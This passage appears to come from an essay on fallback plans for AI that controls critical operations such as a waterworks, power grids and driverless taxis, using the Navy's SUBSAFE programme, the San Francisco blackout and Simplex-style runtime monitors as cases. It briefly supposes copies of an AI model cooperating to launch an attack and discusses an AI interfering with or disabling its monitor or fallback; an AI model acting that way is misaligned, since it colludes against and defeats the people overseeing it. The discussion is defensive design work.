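It is good evidence, because no test programme would deliberately put a submarine through such a crash. But the crew had an easier task than the Thresher's, because no water was coming in and the reactor kept running. The accident was also not caused by a failed part. The Navy's investigation, as reported by Marine Link (2005), found that the crew's navigation chart did not show the mountain, although other charts aboard showed a hazard there. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation, so a fully certified boat could still have this kind of accident.

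Recovery equipment can do harm even when it works. In February 2001, USS Greeneville demonstrated an emergency blow off Oahu. The submarine came up under the Ehime Maru, a Japanese training ship for high school students, which sank in ten minutes, killing nine people. An abrupt switch to the old controllers at the waterworks could likewise burst a main if nobody had checked the pump speeds first.

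### How the programme decayed

By the mid-1980s, SUBSAFE had gone more than twenty years without losing a certified boat. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of the programme, and in September 1985 it made the safety office an independent organisation. The new office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed in service. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to review the programme. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

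Sullivan told Congress the Navy had found that past success had led to an unacceptable level of complacency. People had started to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements, and they had grown lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. These problems had not changed the number of submarines lost, so the Navy could not have detected them from that number. It found them by inspecting the work.

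Inspection missed a fraud that began at about the same time. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, later owned by Bradken, that cast steel for submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017, she falsified strength and toughness results for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Washington state public radio station KNKX (2022). The Justice Department says she falsified results for more than 200 productions of steel and describes Bradken as the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield castings for submarines. Thomas pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. The judge called it a crime of "pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than those who set the standards, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

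SUBSAFE relies on records to certify submarines, and for about three decades some of the test records for their hull steel were false. Fox News reported that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines. No submarine sank because of the steel; the hulls presumably had enough strength in reserve. That outcome counts against the idea that accurate paperwork explains SUBSAFE's safety record. Auditors who trace a part back to its test certificate learn little if the laboratory invented the result, so they would have to retest some of the metal themselves.

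In another failure, the new submarine Vermont lost its SUBSAFE certification in January 2020, before it joined the fleet, because of an undocumented condition on the boat. It also lost its fly-by-wire certification. Stephen Kirkup, Electric Boat's director of quality assurance, told employees about it in *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2020) and called the loss of confidence "unprecedented". The process had certified a boat that it should have stopped, which is a serious error. But someone found the error, and the certification was revoked even though doing so at that stage embarrassed everyone involved.

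The Navy still faces pressure to move faster. Hill (2026), in *US Navy ditch SSN post-shakedown in 'calculated risk'*, reports that it skipped one new submarine's post-shakedown period, the time in the yard when workers fix problems found during the first months at sea. Skipping this period does not in itself waive a SUBSAFE requirement, and there is no public sign that the Navy waived one. Still, the Navy made a similar trade-off between maintenance and time before the Scorpion went to sea uncertified.

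### The case for copying SUBSAFE

The argument for applying the Navy's method to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. SUBSAFE caused the Navy's good record.
2. We know which features of SUBSAFE were responsible.
3. Sites that put AI in control can reproduce those features and the conditions they depend on.
4. Therefore the same method would make recovery from AI failure dependable at those sites.

The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the first premise, that SUBSAFE contributed to the record. The second premise has less support. Leveson names more than a dozen features she thinks contributed to the programme's success, including written requirements, verifiable evidence, yearly training, peer audits, and managers willing to refuse. These are plausible causes, and the people who run the programme agree with many of them. But the Navy never tried them separately. It added periodic inspections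 in 1969 and audits of whole organisations in 1986, and it lost no certified submarine before or after either change, so the loss record can't show whether either helped.

Naval Reactors makes it even harder to decide which of SUBSAFE's features to copy. Both programmes operate on the same submarines, and NASA's team chose both as examples of high reliability. SUBSAFE depends on a separate safety office that can challenge everyone else, but NASA found that Naval Reactors considered a separate safety or quality office unnecessary because it had built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary engineering organisation. The Navy's experience therefore does not prove that every successful programme needs an independent safety office, though one may be a good idea at a waterworks.

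The features the two share may be a better guide. Both set firm technical requirements and check that people meet them, encourage disagreement before a decision, and train people repeatedly on past accidents. A company that copied these features would at least be copying something that worked under two different kinds of organisation.

Leveson argues that most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry. The programme involves about 40,000 people, so its success does not depend on being small. Many of them work for private contractors, which meet the requirements while running a business. Leveson also argues that safety need not reduce performance, because safer operations have fewer stoppages and are generally more efficient over a long period. The main difference she sees between the Navy and a commercial company is their basic goals.

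That difference may matter more than she allows. Contractors follow SUBSAFE because their customer will not accept an uncertified submarine. A waterworks can likewise refuse to buy an uncertified AI system, but someone else has to require certification of the waterworks itself. The Navy also benefits from having one product and one mission, which Sullivan says brings uniform training and qualifications. Its staff also share the memory of a disaster. Each year, their training includes a video about the Thresher and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Hundreds of separate water utilities, each with different equipment, would have to build similar habits without that history.

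### NASA's attempt to learn from the Navy

NASA has already tried to transfer the method. In August 2002, it began a formal exchange with the Navy to compare how submarines and human space flight handled safety. Lloyd lists several similarities between the two, including extreme environments, large amounts of energy, and complicated vehicles that must keep meeting critical requirements for long periods away from any repair yard.

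NASA's team had spent about five months on the exchange when the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. The team stopped work until mid-April. According to NAVSEA, the board that investigated the accident later named SUBSAFE as one of three safety programmes that could serve as models for NASA. In its July 2003 report, the team proposed strengthening engineering organisations and independent safety analysis. It also suggested giving independent technical and safety staff a larger part in critical decisions, and giving engineers more places to air disagreements.

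Leveson reports that after the accident NASA moved responsibility for safety standards out of the individual projects, where budgets and deadlines had weakened them. The shuttle programme then flew 22 more missions without a loss before it ended in 2011. But the programme had lost two vehicles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without any reform. NASA's experience therefore shows that another large organisation can adopt parts of the Navy's structure, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether those parts work there.

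The shuttle was also harder to certify than a submarine. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that it had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flight with a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades, and nobody fully understood why. If NASA had been required to resolve every such uncertainty before launch, the shuttle would not have flown.

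### Certifying the fallback instead of the AI

An AI controller is more like the shuttle than a submarine's hull. Seawater has presented the same basic danger since 1963, and engineers can calculate the pressure at any depth. Nobody can list all the ways the AI at the waterworks might fail. Neither its vendor nor the operators can fully explain why it chose a particular pump speed, and the vendor may replace the model several times a year, so the tests it passed in March may be a poor guide to its behaviour in June.

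Dulac and colleagues make a general version of this objection. They criticise researchers who drew lessons from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents seemed remarkably rare. People in those organisations know nearly everything technical about their work, and the technology changes slowly. They argue that advice drawn from such organisations is of limited use where technical knowledge is incomplete. Leveson thinks SUBSAFE can transfer to industry, but this criticism seems to apply to SUBSAFE too, since hulls, valves and welds are also stable and well understood.

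The recovery path does not require anyone to certify the AI, though the objection would be a strong one if it did. SUBSAFE prepares for leaks as well as trying to prevent them. The waterworks can likewise assume that the AI will eventually fail, and apply the strict rules only to the equipment inside the certification boundary. That equipment can stay simple and unchanged for years while the vendor changes the AI as often as it likes.

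The fallback also doesn't need a complete list of AI failures. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. The dangers to the town's water all involve chlorine, pressure or the reservoir level, a much shorter list than the ways an AI can go wrong. A fault in the model, an intruder and a bad update could all cause the same low chlorine reading, and the old controllers would respond the same way to each.

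The Thresher itself is an example, because the Navy may have been wrong about what started the accident. Cox reports that acoustic experts think something other than flooding shut down the reactor. At the submarine's depth, they say, water would have burst in so forcefully that any leak would have been extremely loud, yet recordings of the sinking contain no such sound. The Navy has not accepted this. Myles (2026), in *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication*, still gives a piping failure in a saltwater system as the most probable cause.

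If the experts are right, the Navy replaced thousands of pipe joints to prevent a failure that did not sink the Thresher. The new joints were still worthwhile, since hundreds of the old ones may have been substandard. A recovery measure can be useful even if investigators misidentify the cause of an accident. The improved blow system would have helped under either explanation, because the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks whatever had shut down the reactor.

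The reply has limits. A fallback is useful only if someone recognises the failure while there is still time to use it. The AI must not be able to disable the fallback or put the plant in a state the fallback can't recover from. Extra safety equipment can also introduce new dangers. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, in which a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. A fallback almost as complicated as the AI would likewise bring back most of the original problem.

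Some operations may have no simple fallback that can keep them running. At Yokkaichi, for example, the only alternatives to the AI are a skilled person or a shutdown. The waterworks should be able to fall back on its old controllers, which ran the plant until two years ago, as long as the river, the pumps and the town's demand have not changed too much since then.

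## Choosing what the operation falls back to

A distillation column can shut down if its AI fails, but a town's water supply can't stop for long. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a defined state in which it stays safe. A fail-operational system keeps working at full performance despite the fault. A fail-degraded system also keeps working safely, but in a degraded mode with lower performance.

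*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature and finds that people in the car industry often use these terms without defining them. It also cites two useful points from other fields. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz holds that a safe state is a property of the system being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. An AI that shuts itself down cleanly at a waterworks has not helped the town if the pumps stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

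### Operations that can stop and operations that can't

A chemical unit is usually the easiest case. It has sensors and logic, separate from the normal controls, that trip the unit if pressure or temperature passes a limit. A trip moves the valves to preset positions within seconds, without the AI or an operator. This makes the unit fail-safe for failures that push pressure or temperature past a limit. A trip does not protect against an AI that slowly spoils the product at normal pressure, and it may upset the units upstream and downstream.

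A generator can trip too, but a power grid has no equivalent safe shutdown because the loss of power is itself the harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency operators received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with the usual 507, and some of the 801 came from people stuck in lifts.

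A grid's fallback therefore has to keep power flowing, even if that means cutting off some districts to save the rest. It may also have to act faster than people can. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing electrical load within milliseconds, which they would fully automate, with built-in safeguards and fallback mechanisms. Human operators can restore service afterwards, but they are too slow to be the first fallback for that job.

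On a hospital ward where an AI controls the drug pumps, the right fallback differs from one pump to the next. Stopping is probably safest for a painkiller that could suppress breathing, but stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill them within minutes. The ward has to keep running, so someone has to choose a fallback for each pump and drug, and check that there are enough nurses to handle all the fallbacks at once.

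A driverless car can always fall back to braking, but that may not be safe. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the minimal risk may still be too high. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and found the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions.

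For four years, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed for the definition to require that a stop meet some minimum standard of safety. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses the power cut in San Francisco, which happened while hundreds of driverless taxis were on the streets. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

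### The San Francisco power cut

The taxis belonged to Waymo, a division of Alphabet. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

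Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point. The company says they had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, the answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

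The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

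According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic. At least three of them got in the way of emergency crews. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of their path. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because of another. A third blocked a fire engine, and a dispatcher who called the company about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

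City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, including 53 minutes on one call. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The hotline had already failed in a similar way on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but left cars on the streets.

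Waymo has few remote helpers for the size of its fleet. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that about half are in the Philippines. The helpers answer requests and give advice, which the driving software can reject, but they do not drive the cars.

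This staffing can work well while cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. Waymo has not published its real rates, but suppose, for illustration, that 70 helpers can each answer one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes. Smith adds that poor sorting of requests can make delays keep growing, especially when one stopped car is blocking another that is ahead of it in the queue.

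Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waiting for advice is a cautious response for one car at one junction, but when a whole fleet waited, it depended on having enough helpers, and the cars blocked the roads when the helpers fell behind.

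The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If the cars had lost all wireless contact, helpers could not have answered them, no matter how many were available.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals, which should let it respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. That should make the AI more reliable in a power cut, but it won't help with other causes of mass stoppages. In July 2026 the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). In November Waymo paused service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic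 jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, 2026).

### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it costs | How long it can last | AI failures it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Lost output, plus harm to people who need the service | Indefinitely for many chemical units, hours for a waterworks, no time at all for a grid | Those that have already done damage, such as letting bad water into the reservoir |
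| Conventional controller | Upkeep of a second system, and usually less efficient operation | Months or longer, if the plant has not changed too much | Those that start in a sensor or valve it shares with the AI, or leave the plant in a condition it can't handle |
| Older or weaker AI | Storage, computing capacity and repeated testing against the current plant | Until changes in the plant make it out of date | Those that the two models have in common, or that affect the computers running both |
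| Another supplier's AI | A second contract, integration and testing | As long as the contract and the supplier do | Those that come from similar training data, shared sensors or a shared cloud service |
| Manual operation | Enough trained staff on every shift | Hours or days, until people tire | Those that move faster than people can act, or corrupt the readings they rely on |

A conventional controller is usually the best fallback where one can do the job, because engineers can analyse how it will respond. The Yokkaichi chemical plant has no such controller for its column, so its staff would have to fall back to manual control. Losing the AI's 40% saving in steam would raise steam use by about two-thirds, and the added cost would give managers a reason to hurry the AI back into service.

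Manual operation needs the least equipment, and plants often name it as the fallback without checking whether it would work. Few respondents to the SANS survey were confident that it would last more than two days. Manual operation may still be the right second fallback, for use if the conventional controller also fails.

### Falling back to another AI

Some operations have no conventional controller to replace the AI and involve too much work for people to do by hand. A proposal called "safe fallback" addresses this by having regulators require AI providers to prepare and test a way of switching each important use of a model to something weaker but more trustworthy, such as an older model or a system without AI.

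Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch its network for intruders, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are cooperating to launch an attack. The provider would immediately send the company's requests to the previous model, in a format already adapted for that model. Human security experts would add their own monitoring. The newer model would return to service only after the provider had found and fixed the fault.

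The proposal's main strength is that it makes switching off a dangerous AI less disruptive. A provider that knows hospitals and power companies depend on its model may hesitate to withdraw it on incomplete evidence. If they can manage for a week on an older model, the provider can withdraw the current one on suspicion and investigate afterwards. Governments already require hospitals to have backup power for a similar reason.

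A fallback model related to the one that failed may share its fault. An older model from the same company probably learned from much of the same data and may run on the same servers. It protects well against faults introduced by the latest update, but poorly against older ones. Using another supplier's model reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Capacity could also be a problem. If a provider withdraws a widely used model, all its customers need the previous version within minutes, so the provider needs enough computers ready to run it. San Francisco had too few remote helpers to handle a similar surge.

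An older model also isn't necessarily safe. Last year's model at the waterworks may dose chlorine badly because the river has changed since the model was trained. An AI fallback is still far better than none, and for tasks such as network monitoring it may be the only kind that can keep up. Where a conventional controller can do the job, as at the waterworks, an older model is better as an extra option than as the final fallback.

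### Setting limits on disruption

The people who choose a fallback also have to state the minimum service it must provide, how quickly it must start and how long it must last. British financial regulators impose a similar requirement on banks and other large financial firms. Under *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* in the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, a firm must set an "impact tolerance" for disruption to each important business service.

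A service's impact tolerance is the most disruption it can suffer before the harm to the firm's clients or to the financial system becomes intolerable. According to the rulebook definition in ACT Wiki's *Impact tolerance*, the firm measures it as a length of time, along with any other relevant metrics. A bank might decide that customers can go without its payment service for up to four hours. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* proposed that firms identify important services by looking at consequences beyond their own commercial interests.

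Firms also had until 31 March 2025 to finish mapping what each service depends on and testing whether it could stay within its tolerance, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects firms to meet their tolerances whether or not they use outside suppliers (PRA guidance). Under such a rule, a waterworks would still be responsible for maintaining the water supply if its AI vendor failed.

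The approach suits AI because the limit depends on harm to customers, whatever caused the disruption. But a firm sets its own tolerance and may be tempted to choose one it can already meet. The regulators also expect firms to plan for "severe but plausible" disruption, and someone has to judge what is plausible. Waymo, for example, called the power cut a "unique challenge", though cities lose power from time to time.

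A limit measured only in time would also miss some of the worst AI failures. A waterworks can send out undertreated water without any interruption in service, so it needs limits on water quality as well.

### A specification for the waterworks

The waterworks can stop its pumps for a while because the reservoir holds about ten hours' supply when full. That makes shutdown a useful first fallback, as long as another one takes over before the reservoir runs low. A specification might look like this, with the clock starting when chlorine or pressure first leaves its limits, whether or not anyone has noticed:

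| Fallback | Minimum service | Ready within | Must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps off | Normal supply from the reservoir | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Old controllers | Normal supply, with chlorine within legal limits | 30 minutes | 30 days |
| Operators working by hand | 70% of normal output, with hand-tested chlorine within legal limits | 2 hours | 36 hours |

The ten-minute limit works only if water takes longer than that to travel from the dosing point to the reservoir. The limit also has to leave time for the pumps to slow down without a pressure surge. The old controllers need to last until the vendor has found the fault in the AI and staff have retested it. If the controllers fail too, operators have to keep the operation running until technicians repair them, with 36 hours allowed for the repair.

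Whether 36 hours is possible depends on how much water is in store:

time available = usable storage ÷ (demand − output)

Storage is measured in hours of normal demand, and demand and output are fractions of normal. Suppose the reservoir holds eight hours' supply when the AI fails. The town uses two hours' worth while operators get ready, and the waterworks keeps another two for fighting fires, which leaves four. At 70% output and normal demand, the remaining water lasts 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13 hours. If the town agrees to cut its use to 80% of normal, the water lasts 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 hours, just enough to meet the specification. Also raising output to 75% would extend this to 80 hours, enough for the 72 hours that some people propose as a test of running without AI.

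The AI must therefore never let the reservoir fall below eight hours' supply, even though it could save money by pumping less when electricity is expensive. The waterworks also needs a way to ask 80,000 people to use less water, and some evidence that they would.

The specification should list the failures it covers: an AI that freezes, chooses bad settings, receives a faulty update or is taken over by an intruder who has not reached any other system. The old controllers do not protect against a drifting chlorine sensor, so an operator has to test a water sample by hand before relying on those controllers. If underdosed water has already reached the reservoir, none of these fallbacks makes it safe to drink. The waterworks would have to tell people to boil the water, but could still supply it for toilets and fire hydrants.

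### When no fallback is good enough

Sometimes nobody can write a specification that the available fallbacks would meet. The operator can then pay to improve them, for example with a larger reservoir or more night staff. Otherwise the AI should have less authority. It could recommend settings for a person to approve, or control equipment directly only within a range that the fallback can handle.

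Brettin and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for cars that people drive remotely. Companies now decide where to allow such driving mainly by network quality, although it is almost impossible to guarantee a connection. They would instead allow it only where a dedicated onboard system could bring the car to an acceptably safe stop if the connection failed. The equivalent at the waterworks would be to let the AI control the pumps only while the old controllers work and the reservoir holds at least eight hours' supply.

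Regulators can also limit how much depends on one AI. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after the blackout regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The state's new rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), do not require such proof. They require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, though such an order won't move a stuck car. The department can now also restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so it could keep a fleet small enough for the available helpers and retrieval crews.

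Limiting the use of an AI system does harm if the system is safer than what it replaces. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo official cited data showing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. That is the company's own comparison, but if it is even roughly right, banning the cars for lack of a perfect fallback could cause more injuries than it prevented. Limiting the number of cars until the fallback improves would preserve some of the benefit.

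The case against letting an AI control an operation is strongest when the AI's failure could harm many people at once and nothing else could take over in time. Suppose an AI lets a power grid run closer to its limits than conventional controls can manage. Switching the AI off would risk a blackout, even if it had a good record. The grid's operators should either give up the extra capacity or wait to put the AI in control until they have built a fallback that can handle that capacity.

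## Automatic switching from the AI to a verified controller

The old controllers at the waterworks can help only if they take over in time. That could take hours if it depends on the night operator noticing a strange reading. Runtime assurance automates the handover by using a monitor that watches an unverified controller while the plant is running and switches control to a verified one before the plant becomes unsafe.

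The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A high-performance controller that is unverified, and perhaps unverifiable, normally runs the plant. A simpler, verified controller is ready to take over. A monitor, also simple enough to verify, selects which controller's commands reach the equipment. Crenshaw (2008) described the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

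*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the Boeing 777 as working roughly this way. Boeing developed sophisticated new flight software for the aircraft. A second controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the 747's laws can handle.

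The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the aircraft's path with the terrain, so it could act without information about the cause of the dive.

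### The recoverable set

A monitor that waits for something to go wrong will often switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

The monitor therefore needs a specification of the recoverable set, the conditions from which the fallback can still bring the operation to safety without breaking a limit on the way. This set depends on the fallback as well as the system it controls. Better brakes, for example, would let a car recover from a higher speed or at a shorter distance from an obstacle.

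The fallback must also end in a safe state. A car can remain parked, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback might fly it in circles over safe ground.

The switching rule is to accept the AI's action only if every state it could lead to before the next check is still recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once. In symbols, let R be the recoverable set, and let F(x, u) be all the states the plant could reach before the next check if it is now in state x and the AI takes action u. The monitor accepts u only if

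F(x, u) ⊆ R

The sensors may leave some doubt about x, in which case the condition has to hold for every x that fits their readings.

This rule lets the AI make many mistakes. Sha writes that a command that might lead to instability is always rejected, and any other command gets "the benefit of doubt". For example, the AI can waste electricity all night as long as the fallback controller could still recover the system afterwards.

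### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose filtered water at the waterworks flows into a small tank, and the pumps lift it from there to the reservoir. If the AI runs the pumps too slowly, the tank fills and overflows into the pump room when the water level reaches 10.00 m. The fallback prevents this by closing the tank's inlet valve.

With the pumps stopped and the valve fully open, the level rises by at most 5 cm a minute. The monitor checks it once a minute, using a sensor that may be wrong by 10 cm in either direction. The valve closes steadily over four minutes, so the inflow during that time averages half its full rate, and the level rises by another 10 cm:

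4 minutes × 5 cm per minute × ½ = 10 cm

The recoverable set is therefore every true level below 9.90 m. At 9.95 m nothing has spilled, but the valve can no longer close in time if the pumps are off.

The monitor has only the sensor's reading to go by, and it has to act a check early. Its limit is the overflow level minus the sensor error, the rise before the next check and the rise while the valve closes:

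10.00 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 9.75 m

The system must switch to the verified controller when the reading reaches 9.75 m. If a reading is below 9.75 m, the true level is below 9.85 m, and a minute later it is still below 9.90 m. If the next reading is also below 9.75 m, the same limits hold for another minute. If it is 9.75 m or more, the valve starts to close and the level rises by at most another 10 cm, so the water stops short of 10.00 m.

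A slower valve lowers the limit:

| Time the valve takes to close | Rise while it closes | Reading at which to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 cm | 9.75 m |
| 10 minutes | 25 cm | 9.60 m |
| 20 minutes | 50 cm | 9.35 m |
| 30 minutes | 75 cm | 9.10 m |

Checking less often also lowers the limit, to 9.55 m with the four-minute valve and a check every five minutes. Engineers can't always choose a faster valve, because closing a valve too quickly could cause a pressure surge.

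The waterworks needs a limit like this for each danger, and the limits affect one another. Closing the inlet valve keeps the tank from overflowing, but it cuts off the water that the pumps send to the reservoir. So the tank is recoverable this way only while the reservoir holds enough to supply the town until the valve can reopen. The eight-hour minimum in the waterworks' specification is part of the same recoverable set.

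### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation for the tank doesn't depend on what the AI does, because the pipes and filters limit the rise to 5 cm a minute. The result is the same if the AI freezes, if an intruder controls it, or if it is trying to flood the pump room. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, and that verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

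The guarantee depends on facts about the plant. Suppose the waterworks adds a filter and the water in the tank can now rise 7 cm a minute. A reading just under 9.75 m could mean a true level of almost 9.85 m. The water could then rise 7 cm before the next check and another 14 cm while the valve closes, which would put it about 6 cm over the brim. The pump room would flood even though the monitor worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

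The sensor must also stay within its stated error. If it sticks at 9.50 m, the monitor will never switch. If the AI reads the same sensor, it may be misled at the same time. The valve must close in four minutes, even after a year without use.

The monitor must be correct, run on time and be protected from interference by the AI. Sha lists protection from faults in the unverified software among the properties that engineers must verify. The monitor should also treat a lack of commands as a failure, since a frozen AI sends no bad commands to reject.

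*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with most of these features. A neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a simple conventional controller as the fallback. Both ran on one chip, but separate virtual machines isolated the network from the monitor and the motor. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked the pendulum's state and whether the network's commands were arriving on time.

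The team estimated which positions and speeds the conventional controller could recover from, and expressed the result as an index where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 was the edge of the recoverable set. The monitor switched to the conventional controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. After a strong push, the network began to lose control of the pendulum, and the conventional controller took over and steadied it.

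However, the monitor checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict where the network's next command might send it. The team acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem never arose in their tests. At the waterworks, the same omission would mean switching at 9.80 m without allowing for the rise before the next check. That would work on most days, but an unlucky combination of sensor error and stopped pumps would cause an overflow. The experiment is good evidence that fast switching is practical, but it does not demonstrate the full guarantee.

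### The price of needless switching

A cautious monitor will sometimes take control from an AI that was doing nothing wrong. The 9.75 m limit assumes that the sensor reads 10 cm too low and the pumps are off. If instead the sensor read 10 cm too high and the AI was about to speed up the pumps, the true level would be 9.65 m, with 35 cm to spare, and the monitor would still close the valve. An AI that keeps the tank nearly full could trigger this every night.

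Each needless switch gives up some of the AI's benefit and may disturb the plant. It also gives people a reason to disable the monitor. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They tested what counted as interference by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system they chose waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain for a successful recovery.

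Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the trade-off in a driving simulator. They made an AI driver fail to detect a stationary obstacle and ran each arrangement ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone hit it in all ten runs, while a safety layer that used laser measurements and a verified detection method stopped the car every time.

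The researchers then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it posed no danger. With the AI alone, the car finished all ten runs. With the safety layer added, it finished only one, because the layer couldn't detect which lane the obstacle was in and braked needlessly. When the researchers gave the safety layer the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven, still without a collision.

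That improvement makes the safety layer depend partly on the AI. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the obstacle detection fails but the lane estimate is correct. If both fail, the new arrangement can be riskier than a safety layer that ignores the AI. Both outputs came from the same driving model and the same sensors, so a joint failure is plausible. The tests also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

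Better information about the plant can reduce needless switching without requiring any trust in the AI. A sensor accurate to 2 cm would raise the tank's limit to 9.83 m. The monitor could also use different limits at different times. If the filters run at half flow overnight, the level can rise by only 2.5 cm a minute, so the limit could be about 9.82 m. This higher limit is valid only if the flow stays low until the valve has closed.

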